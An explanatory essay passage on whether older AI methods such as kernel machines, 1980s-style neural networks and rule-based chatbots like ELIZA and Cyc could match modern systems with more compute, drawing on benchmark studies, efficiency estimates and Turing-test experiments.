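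This comparison used only the matching tangent kernel, and Vyas and colleagues say that another kernel might do better. The kernels of Shankar and colleagues did better than the tangent kernel, at least on CIFAR-10. When trained on only a small part of the dataset, they also beat a network of the same design, but adding batch normalisation, a standard training aid, put the network ahead. On 90 small tabular datasets, the tangent kernel was no better than the older Gaussian kernel. Kernels do seem strong where data are scarce. In a test on designed protein variants, the kernels of Adlam and colleagues beat the best reported result in three of six comparisons and did worse in the other three.

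### Rules that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Well before these experiments, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux showed in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* why some kernel machines can need many training examples. The Gaussian kernel they studied is local, meaning that training examples far from a new input hardly affect that input's score. Along any straight line through the space of inputs, a Gaussian kernel machine with k examples can change its answer at most 2k times. If the right answer alternates 2,000 times along some line, the machine therefore needs at least 1,000 examples, however simple the pattern is to describe.

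Their other example is parity, or whether a string of d ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. A Gaussian kernel machine that gets every string right needs at least 2^(d−1) examples, which is about 537 million for 30 digits. If the Gaussians could be centred anywhere, instead of only on the data, 31 Gaussians would be enough. Bengio and colleagues don't show that any training method would find those 31 centres, so the result shows a limit of the kernel but doesn't show that neural networks do better. The limit also matters less if real data vary in only a few directions, as pictures may. The convolutional kernels, moreover, are not local in this simple sense.

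A different argument applies to every fixed kernel. Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, say the 17th and the 402nd. The learner isn't told which two. There are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, each giving a different rule.

From n examples, a kernel machine can only form weighted sums of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), plus a constant. The labels affect the weights but not the functions. Since the possible rules are all uncorrelated with one another, a small set of functions cannot come close to many of them. Averaged over the rules, the share of the label's variation that the machine can capture is at most

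(n + 1) ÷ 499,500

With 50,000 examples this is about 10% for any kernel, however long the computer runs. A method that tried every pair would need about 40 examples, because a wrong pair matches each label only half the time, and the chance that any wrong pair matches all 40 is below one in a million. A neural network doesn't try pairs one by one and needs more examples, but it can increase the weights on the two coordinates that help and then rely little on the other 998.

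*What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) proves a result of this kind for more realistic networks. For some simple functions, a trained network reaches a much smaller error than any kernel method with the same number of examples. These theorems fit Kosoy's condition unusually well because they fix the data and put no limit on compute, so kernel methods have a performance ceiling on these functions that more compute can't raise.

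The argument's weak point is its assumption that pictures of cats resemble random strings of +1 and −1. A kernel can do well if its designer already knows roughly what matters, and a convolutional kernel builds in much of that knowledge. The data can also make the task easier. If the 998 irrelevant coordinates varied only between +0.01 and −0.01, they would barely affect the distance between two inputs, and a plain Gaussian kernel would learn the rule quickly.

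*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) analyses this case with a "highly stylized" model. In the model, the label depends on a few directions in the data, and kernels do better the more the inputs' variation is concentrated in those directions. In the paper's experiments, the kernels' accuracy fell rapidly with added noise, while the networks' accuracy fell much less. Natural images probably lie between the cases where kernels do well and those where they fail, which would fit kernels trailing by about five points rather than failing completely. Shankar and colleagues left open whether the gap is a fundamental limit of kernels or an engineering problem, and the 2020 paper's theorems don't settle that question for photographs.

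### Kernels that learn features

The bound in the example depends on functions that ignore the labels, so a kernel that adapts to the labels can escape it. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed one in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Their Recursive Feature Machine measures the distance between inputs x and z as

√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

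where M is a table of weights that determines how much each coordinate, and each pair of coordinates, counts. The method repeats three steps.

1. It fits an ordinary kernel machine. In the first round M is the identity matrix, and all coordinates count equally.
2. At every training example, it calculates the gradient of the machine's prediction with respect to the input. This shows which coordinates the prediction depends on there.
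3. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, averages the results, and uses the average as the new M.

With the product rule above, a perfect fit would have the gradient x₄₀₂ at coordinate 17, x₁₇ at coordinate 402, and zero everywhere else. The new M would then have a weight of 1 on each of those coordinates and almost nothing elsewhere, so the next kernel machine would effectively work with two coordinates instead of 1,000. In practice, the first fit is poor, so M at first gives the right coordinates only slightly more weight, and further rounds have to widen the difference. In one test, a few pixels in the shape of a star revealed the class of each picture, and the machine's accuracy rose as M's weight became concentrated on those pixels.

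This kernel method can match or beat neural networks on tables of mixed numbers and categories, such as patient records. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin (2025), in *xRFM*, combined it with a decision tree that splits large datasets into parts, and learned separate features for each part. In their own tests against 31 other methods, including recent neural networks built for tables, xRFM came first across 100 datasets where the target was a number and was competitive with the best across 200 classification datasets.

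Photographs are harder for recursive feature machines. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes the method as learning one linear transformation of the input and then applying a standard kernel. One transformation is enough when the same coordinates matter in every example, but a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, and a deep network learns a series of transformations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues matched features most closely in the first layer of networks without convolutions. The theory is also at an early stage. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that n examples with d coordinates determine the feature table to within an error of order √(d/n), but only for linear models. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version of the method to close a remaining gap to neural networks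 on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

The recursive feature machine's success on tables is better counted as progress in algorithms. One could call the method old, since each round is a standard kernel fit and averaging gradients in this way is a classical statistical technique. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) also shows that the linear version generalises a well-studied older algorithm, iteratively reweighted least squares. But Kosoy asked about support vector machines as they were, with a fixed similarity formula, and researchers added the step that revises the formula after studying how neural networks learn features. The convolutional kernels' formulas also came from neural networks, and even these kernels stayed behind on CIFAR-10.

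## Older neural networks on newer hardware

The neural networks that displaced support vector machines in 2012 were similar to ones researchers had trained in the 1980s to read handwritten digits. A neural network can use extra compute to learn better features, which a classifier with a fixed kernel cannot do. This makes neural networks the old method most likely to catch up on better hardware, and on some tasks they did.

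### Backpropagation and convolution

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter of a network affects its error, starting at the output and working backwards. For example, a network might turn an input x into h = w × x, and then into an output y = a × h. With x = 1, w = 0.5 and a = 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1. A small increase in a raises the output by h = 0.5 times that increase, and a small increase in w raises it by a × x = 2 times that increase. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect, so with a step size of 0.1, a becomes 2.05, w becomes 0.7, and the output rises to 1.435. Each further layer multiplies the correction by another factor. If these factors are below one, almost nothing reaches the early layers, which made deep networks hard to train. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward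 one, so a training step takes about three times as much as using the network once.

In a plain multilayer network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional network instead applies one small filter across the whole picture. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates the difference with a picture two pixels high and three wide. A two-by-two filter fits in two positions, so it produces two outputs with four weights, each used twice. A plain layer with six inputs and two outputs would need 12 weights. The convolutional network therefore has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape can appear anywhere, which a plain network has to learn from examples. The plain network would do equally well if the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same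 way.

### Plain networks on a graphics card

By 2010 most researchers had given up on plain networks for reading handwritten digits. The standard test was MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. A plain network with 800 units in one hidden layer, between the input and output, had an error rate of 0.70%. Elaborate support vector machines and convolutional networks did better, with a record of 0.39%. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) suspected that plain networks had been too small. They trained five larger ones with standard backpropagation on a single graphics card, which ran the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

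| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 44 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 67 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 115 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 108 | 44 |

The best network had an error of 0.35%. Training it at a fortieth of the speed would have taken about six months. It misclassified only four fewer digits than the previous record holder, which could easily be chance, but a method that people had dismissed had at least matched the best. The following year, the same researchers reported an error of 0.31% for a group of plain networks that voted, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

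Part of the training method was more recent. Before every pass, the program randomly stretched, rotated and bent all 60,000 pictures, partly with a 2003 technique that imitates the tremor of a writer's hand. Cireşan and colleagues say the network's 12 million weights did not just memorise the training set because the network was rarely trained on the same picture twice. This used extra compute in place of extra data, and it met Kosoy's condition that the original pictures stay the same. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important" than progress in algorithms. One task is weak evidence for that, especially an easy one in which the digits are small and centred and the best methods already made almost no errors.

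### The digit network of 1989

Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, tried to separate the contributions of algorithms, data and compute in 2022. He rebuilt a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read digits from zip codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images, in 23 passes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times faster. He believed the original images were lost, so he used MNIST digits instead, shrunk to the same 16 by 16 pixels. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

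Karpathy then modernized the training without enlarging the network. He made the four changes below in order, keeping each one as he added the next.

| Version | Training pictures | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern error measure | 7,291 | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the parameters | 7,291 | 72 |
| Randomly shifted pictures, 60 passes | 7,291 | 43 |
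| Dropout and ReLU, 80 passes | 7,291 | 32 |
| Rebuilt network with more data, 100 passes | 50,000 | 54 |
| All changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. ReLU replaces a unit's negative outputs with zero.

Better methods removed 50 errors, and more data alone removed 28. Added to the better methods, the extra data removed only eight more errors, probably because training on shifted pictures had already provided some of the same benefit. Karpathy judged every version on the same test digits, so differences of a few errors mean little.

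Karpathy found that extra training passes with the original method and images brought no substantial improvement. The modern version needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken the Sun workstation 12 days instead of three, but that still left most of the 3,000-fold speedup unused. Using the rest would have required a larger network, which Karpathy did not train, although he expected most further gains to come from one. His experiment shows that this particular network could improve only so much, while the results of Cireşan and colleagues suggest that networks of the same general kind could keep improving if they were made larger.

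### What was old in AlexNet

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, followed the same plan as LeCun's network, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all trained together by backpropagation. Its designers added ReLU, which already existed, and dropout, which was new. They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the training images and split the work between two GPUs.

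The change in size was much larger. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network, and trained on 175 times as many pictures. LeCun's network needed about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per picture, which comes to roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the whole training run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, over seven million times as much. Training AlexNet on the Sun workstation would have taken about 60,000 years.

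LessWrong users disagreed about how to read this history when discussing an older debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. One participant thought events had favoured Hanson, since "implementing old methods more vigorously" was more or less how modern deep learning began. AlexNet's designers had not invented convolution, ReLU or backpropagation. The same participant challenged the others to name anything important that had worked without a lot of compute.

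The main reply was that researchers' effort and thinking time had been scarcer than hardware. On this view, researchers given modern GPUs in 2008 would still have needed many years to arrive at GPT-3. If they had instead been given the recipe for a small GPT model, they could have had it working within a year, on their existing GPUs or on purpose-built chips. Thinking of experiments, writing the code and analysing the results took more time than waiting for training runs, and working out how to scale up a method was itself an algorithmic advance. A further argument was that if compute had been the bottleneck, whoever had the most money would have had the best models. In practice, technology companies with the right researchers could usually find enough money to come close.

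Nobody can test directly whether hardware or ideas held neural networks back in 2008, but the networks built to read handwritten digits give each side some support. Nvidia released a convenient way to program its graphics cards in 2007, and Cireşan and colleagues got their result three years later with hardly any new ideas, so hardware had probably been limiting plain networks. But Karpathy's improvements would have run on the 1989 workstation in 12 days, so LeCun's team had the hardware to use them and lacked only the ideas. AlexNet is harder to square with the view that ideas were the limit, because no training recipe would have made up for 60,000 years of computing. By 2008 the hardware was far closer to sufficient, so better ideas could have made more difference.

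### Rematches with larger networks

The success of plain networks on digits did not carry over to photographs. When Bachmann and colleagues trained modernised plain networks on only the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the best reached 75.4% accuracy after 5,000 passes over altered copies of the pictures. ResNet-18, a convolutional network from 2015, reached 93.2%, and even the best kernel machines do much better than 75.4%. On ImageNet, the plain network reached 31.7% and ResNet-18 reached 69.7%, although the plain network was given the pictures at reduced size.

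More data changed the result on CIFAR-10, the easier task. Bachmann and colleagues trained a plain network on about 12 million labelled pictures and then adapted it to each test. It reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and 95.5% when it averaged its answers over 100 random crops of each picture. With the same averaging, it reached only 51.5% on ImageNet, well below AlexNet. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that the network had trouble finding objects away from the centre of the picture, and the improvement from cropping supports this.

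The whole training run took about 100 hours on one GPU, so compute was hardly the obstacle. Bachmann and colleagues' measurements imply that, with a thousand times more compute, a plain network should have about 11 times as many parameters and 90 times as many pictures, whereas a transformer should have roughly 32 times as many of each. The plain network needs the extra examples to learn what is built into the convolutional filter. It also needed newer methods. Without layer normalisation, a technique from 2016 that keeps the units' outputs in a similar range, the researchers could not train reliably at every size.

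Convolutional networks have held up much better against vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat the patches like words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced vision transformers and reported that they needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks called ResNets to reach the same performance. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues considered the original ResNets a weak comparison. They trained NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion labelled pictures. After a final round of training on ImageNet, it reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% with an extra technique.

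| Network | Type | Training compute (thousand TPU core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The transformer results come from other research groups, which used a slightly smaller set of pictures, and Smith and colleagues estimated the hours. NFNet also ran unusually well on the processors they chose. The comparison could therefore miss a small advantage for either kind of network, but not a large one. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had similarly found that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat transformers of similar size.

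These winners are not old networks in Kosoy's sense. NFNet appeared at about the same time as the vision transformer and includes decades of improvements to training. The comparison shows no obvious reason why convolution, an idea from the 1980s, must perform worse than the transformer when designers update the rest of the network and its training. The advantage of transformers may also depend on scale. When Karpathy shrank a vision transformer to match the 1989 network's number of parameters and amount of arithmetic, it did worse than the convolutional version.

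The latest comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks have had different results. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy for an updated vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, half a percentage point more than the best convolutional network in its comparison. On three-dimensional medical scans, *nnFoundation* (2026) found that increasing model size helped transformers a great deal and convolutional networks very little, so its final versions are a large transformer and a small convolutional network. The transformer was stronger on tasks that depend on the whole scan, and the convolutional network on tasks that depend on local detail.

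A network's training method matters as well as its structure. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) tested transformers that learn from unlabelled pictures by predicting one pixel at a time. Extrapolating from smaller runs, it estimates that this method would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 80% on ImageNet. Two established methods get comparable results with 2.1 × 10²⁰ and 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so predicting pixels would take roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much computation. The estimate assumes that the trend continues over four orders of magnitude. If it does, this method could match the established ones, since unlabelled pictures are plentiful.

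### Measured exchange rates

The best-known estimate of how much better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for image classification is the 44-fold reduction on which Cotra based her halving time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) splits it into the number of passes over the pictures and the arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, matched AlexNet with one-eleventh as many passes but about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, so it needed 4.3 times less computation overall. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed one-twenty-second as many passes and half the arithmetic per pass, which gives the factor of 44. On the 1989 workstation, training EfficientNet to match AlexNet would have taken about 1,400 years, compared with 60,000 for AlexNet itself.

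The measured saving depends on details of the test. With five guesses allowed, AlexNet reached 79.1% accuracy after 90 passes through the training data, but it already had 78.8% after 62. If training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30 times instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the size of the newer networks' training steps more smoothly, a small change that often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four. The rate of improvement, however, was similar at a higher accuracy target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy halved every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's level.

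Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate without retraining anything. They fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred ImageNet models:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C rises with the logarithm of training compute and with the year of publication, and D rises with the logarithm of the number of training pictures and with the year. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns C and D each into a number between 0 and 1. The year terms measure improvements in algorithms. They estimate that these improvements halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years that is a factor of about 650, but the interval runs from 10 to two million and easily includes Hernandez and Brown's 44.

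They also divided algorithmic progress into two kinds. In a summary of the study, Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, attributes over 75% of it to algorithms that use compute more efficiently and the rest to algorithms that use data more efficiently. The improvement in data efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero. Most progress therefore acted like a multiple of compute, which is consistent with the simple form A × C. But the fit can't show that the factor A is the same for every compute budget in a given year, because the formula assumes it is.

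### What AlexNet would need today

The factor of 44 does not apply to the compute that AlexNet would need to match a newer network. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, accuracy cannot exceed σ(D) however large C becomes, and σ(D) stays the same if the training pictures do. Their central estimate of σ(D) for the methods and data of 2012 is 0.856. The table gives the compute that those methods would need for higher accuracies with a single guess, calculated from the same estimates.

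| Accuracy on ImageNet | Compute needed, as a multiple of AlexNet's |
|---|---|
| 61% (the formula's value for AlexNet) | 1 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 80% | 100,000 |
| 84% | 450 million |
| 86% and above | No amount is enough |

The best networks trained on ImageNet alone now reach 86% to 87%, just above this ceiling. The ceiling's exact position is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the underlying constant puts it anywhere from 77% to 91%, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside its data. The estimate also assumes that the designers of 2012 could have kept improving their networks by enlarging them. They probably could not have enlarged them very far, because very deep networks were hard to train before residual connections, shortcuts introduced in 2015 that carry corrections past a layer without shrinking them. Normalisation also helped with training. When Hernandez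 and Brown tried a few times to train one of the newer networks without it, the network learned nothing.

The rate of progress therefore depends on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and for 80% every 6.7 months. For 88% it halves every three weeks, because that target is so close to the highest accuracy the data allow that older methods would need extremely large amounts of compute to reach it. Hernandez and Brown's similar rates for AlexNet and ResNet-50 fit this pattern, since both targets are in the range where the rate changes little with the target.

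Comparing networks at a single target accuracy can be misleading. VGG-11, a deeper network from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so a test at AlexNet's level would count it as a step backwards. But its final accuracy was higher than AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown thought the figure of 44 might greatly understate progress in image classification because it leaves out results that were impossible before. They wrote that the compute needed to scale up an older system to match a new capability can be an "astronomical number" that means little, and they recommended comparing the full curves of performance against compute instead.

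## Rule-based chatbots: ELIZA and its successors

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the chatbot in Kosoy's third test, at MIT. It can use hardly any compute, whereas the image classifiers of 2012 could have used much more before they reached their limit. Programs of ELIZA's kind almost certainly can't compete with GPT-3 "at any scale", although in some experiments people have mistaken ELIZA for a human slightly more often than they mistook a modern language model for one.

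### How ELIZA produces a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, kept the program separate from its script, the set of rules for one kind of conversation. A script lists keywords, some of which have a rank. Most keywords come with decomposition patterns, which cut a sentence into numbered parts, and reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts and some stock words. The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me", and the program goes through these steps:

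1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up every word in its list of keywords. On the way it swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. It selects the keyword with the highest rank, which here is "my".
3. It tries the patterns for "my" in order. The first one is: any words, "your", any words, a family word, any words. This fits, with "mother" as part 4 and "takes care of you" as part 5.
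4. The pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn. It used the first one earlier in the conversation ("Tell me more about your family"), so it now takes the second, which is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5.
5. It prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

The ranks matter when a sentence contains several keywords. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". A rule for "I" would only repeat the sentence back, so Weizenbaum gave "everybody" a higher rank, and the program replies with a question about whom the user is thinking of. If a sentence has no keyword, the program falls back on a remark such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user said earlier. When the user typed only "Bullies", ELIZA replied with a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend, whom she had mentioned near the start.

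Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users therefore supplied most of the intelligence in the conversation.

ELIZA needs very little computation. The largest script of 1966 had about 50 keywords, and the program never had to compare a word with more than two of them. A ten-word sentence needs ten look-ups and a few attempts to match a pattern, perhaps 10,000 machine operations, which would have taken a mainframe of the time a fraction of a second. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs about two operations with each of them for every word or piece of a word, so a reply of about 20 words takes around 10¹³ operations. With that much compute, ELIZA could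 work out its reply a billion times, but the reply would be the same. Of the four possible outcomes of a test like Kosoy's, this is the one in which compute is hardly an input to the old method.

### More rules instead of more compute

ELIZA improves when somebody writes a better script. Weizenbaum named the program after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its speech. But he thought the program itself limited how much a better script could help. It throws away almost everything the user types, and it can't draw conclusions. If a man says that he is not married and later mentions his wife, a person would guess that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA couldn't do that without a different program, however many rules its script had. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) described a further version of ELIZA and stressed how much understanding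 depends on context.

Richard Wallace's chatbot A.L.I.C.E., which he began in 1995, had a far larger script than ELIZA, with about 40,000 hand-written pairs of patterns and replies. It won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike chatbot, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. The extra rules presumably helped, since a program with more patterns can give a specific answer to more remarks. But the wins don't measure how much they helped, because the contest ranked chatbots against each other, and no entrant ever won its larger award for passing as human. Developers also tend to write rules for the most common remarks first, so each additional thousand rules probably applies to rarer ones.

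In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to supply the common-sense knowledge that ELIZA lacked. Cyc stores this knowledge in a logical language and has a program that draws conclusions from it. It is by far the largest attempt to get general ability from hand-written rules, though it isn't a chatbot. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge.

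Lenat had already seen a program reach the limits of its rules. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then drifted into trivial arithmetic. Adding rules by hand made it productive again for a while, but running it longer did not.

In 2025 Yuxi Liu published an obituary-style history of Lenat's project, *Cyc*. Over 40 years the project had spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years on about 30 million rules, or roughly $7 a rule and 15,000 rules per person-year. At the same rate, doubling the collection would take another $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and faster computers would do little to reduce either. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and never showed evidence of general intelligence.

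Cyc is a better test of Kosoy's question than ELIZA in one respect, because it can use more compute. Answering a question may require it to search millions of rules for a long chain of reasoning. If ten rules could apply at every step, a chain of n steps would have 10ⁿ possible paths, and a thousand times more compute would add only three steps to a complete search. Cyc's programmers used shortcuts to avoid such searches, so the real gain from more compute may have been larger. But searching cannot supply a fact that nobody has entered. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it rose about a million-fold during Cyc's 40 years, but Lenat's breakthrough did not come.

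It is harder to say whether performance rose with the number of rules, because Cycorp, Lenat's company, was secretive and Cyc has no record on public benchmarks. The number of rules is also a poor measure, since a single general rule about when two groups of animals are distinct can replace an enormous list of statements such as "no mouse is a moose". Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and could explain its choices step by step. Before it could do this, its developers again had to spend time adding new medical information and building a new interface.

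Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, views the project as a whole more favourably than Liu does. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, he credits it with techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale that have since touched most people's lives. This supports Cyc's value as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that the system became generally more capable as it grew.

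### A table of every conversation

Taken literally, "at any scale" allows a system much larger than Cyc. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A team lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block wrote that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would hold a sensible conversation about anything.

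The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible exchanges of 100 words is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most possible 100-word exchanges are gibberish and could be left out, and Block mentions other ways to save space. The programmers could store a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type, so that only the judge's words multiply the possibilities. If the judge types half of the 100 words, this leaves 10²⁰⁰ entries. Restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, would reduce the number to about 10¹⁴⁶. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so at one entry per atom, a tree with the full vocabulary would use them all once the judge had typed 20 words.

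Block knew that the machine was impractical but thought this didn't matter. He wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. Other philosophers have disputed the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for instance, replies that the machine's flaw is in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Either way, the example establishes that hand-written rules have no performance ceiling in principle, at least for conversations of limited length.

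The machine needs little compute, but it needs memory and, above all, somebody to write the replies. Finding one entry in a sorted list of 10⁴⁰⁰ takes only about 1,300 comparisons. A program that searched every line of play in Go would need an impossible amount of compute, but it could work out the best move from the rules of the game. No comparable rules determine which reply in a conversation is sensible. Compute could fill the table only if a program could already judge or write sensible replies, and such a program would make the table unnecessary.

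Block also suggested a more modest machine that would combine a small number of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks. He thought this might do as well as most people, who get bored or misread sentences during a long test. A.L.I.C.E. is close to that design. Block acknowledged that adding more stored conversations would only postpone the explosion in their number.

### ELIZA against language models

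The machine in Block's argument is built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a machine and has to say which it is. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run several such tests with ELIZA as a baseline. In their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), and in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to a single partner and then gave a verdict.

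*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the harder version of the test that Alan Turing originally proposed. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The participants, 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, took turns as judges and as the human partner, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Some language models received only brief instructions. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

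| Partner | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, best instructions | 20% | | |
| GPT-4 | 6% to 50%, depending on instructions | 54% | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | | | 73% |
| People | 66% | 67% | 53% |

The figures are the share of games in which the judge took the partner for a human. The 2025 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a judge who picked the machine as the human had to reject the person. The 53% for people is an average over all their opponents, calculated from the study's counts. When the opponent was ELIZA, judges picked the person 77% of the time.

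Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o in 27 of 125, a difference too small to be meaningful. Even a tie is surprising, because on this measure a program from 1966 matches a 2024 language model with a tiny fraction of the compute. That would make hand-written rules a far more efficient algorithm.

The likely explanation is that judges paid attention mostly to manner. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned the partner's writing style and the flow of the conversation. ELIZA's short, evasive replies contain few facts to get wrong, and they resemble what an uncooperative stranger might well write more than the helpful, polished prose that people now associate with AI. One judge found the real human so unpleasant ("I hope a real human wouldn't be this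 hostile") that they were 87% confident ELIZA was the human.

Instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its score without any further training, which supports this reading. ELIZA also did consistently badly, even if some language models did no better. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave transcripts from the first study to new judges, both people and language models, and ELIZA scored low with all of them. It did badly in 1966 too, in a sense, since Block remarks that people who set out to explore the program's abilities are rarely fooled for long. A faster computer could only have made ELIZA reply sooner, which would not have helped in the 2025 study, because the researchers delayed every machine's messages so that the answers would not arrive suspiciously fast.

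ELIZA's score on tasks with a right answer is easy to predict from its script. If a user asks what 48 plus 76 is, the script matches the keyword "what". It has nine replies for that keyword, including "Why do you ask" and "What answer would please you most", but none gives the sum. If a user asks for a sentence in "francais", ELIZA apologises that it speaks only English. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost without error, translate, and answer questions about a passage it had just read. The 1966 script would score zero on all of these tasks on any computer. Programmers could quickly add arithmetic to ELIZA, but they would then have to add translation, where decades of work on hand-written rules produced mediocre results.

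### Whether ELIZA is a fair test

Someone who thinks compute can substitute for better algorithms can reply that ELIZA was never meant to make use of extra compute. Weizenbaum listed economy in computer time and storage among his constraints, and forecasters do not have programs of that kind in mind. Cotra's halving time came from comparisons among neural networks, all of which improve with training. On this view, ELIZA provides almost no evidence about the value of compute.

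The reply is largely right about ELIZA, but it narrows the original claim. If a better algorithm counts as a multiple of compute only among methods that already use compute well, a forecaster has to know in advance which methods those are. That is easy in hindsight but wasn't in 1984, when Lenat considered neural networks and rejected them as shallow pattern-matching. Yudkowsky's backtest also allowed *any* method from before deep learning, including hand-written rules, which were among the main methods for conversation. Excluding them because they did not scale assumes part of what the backtest was meant to check.

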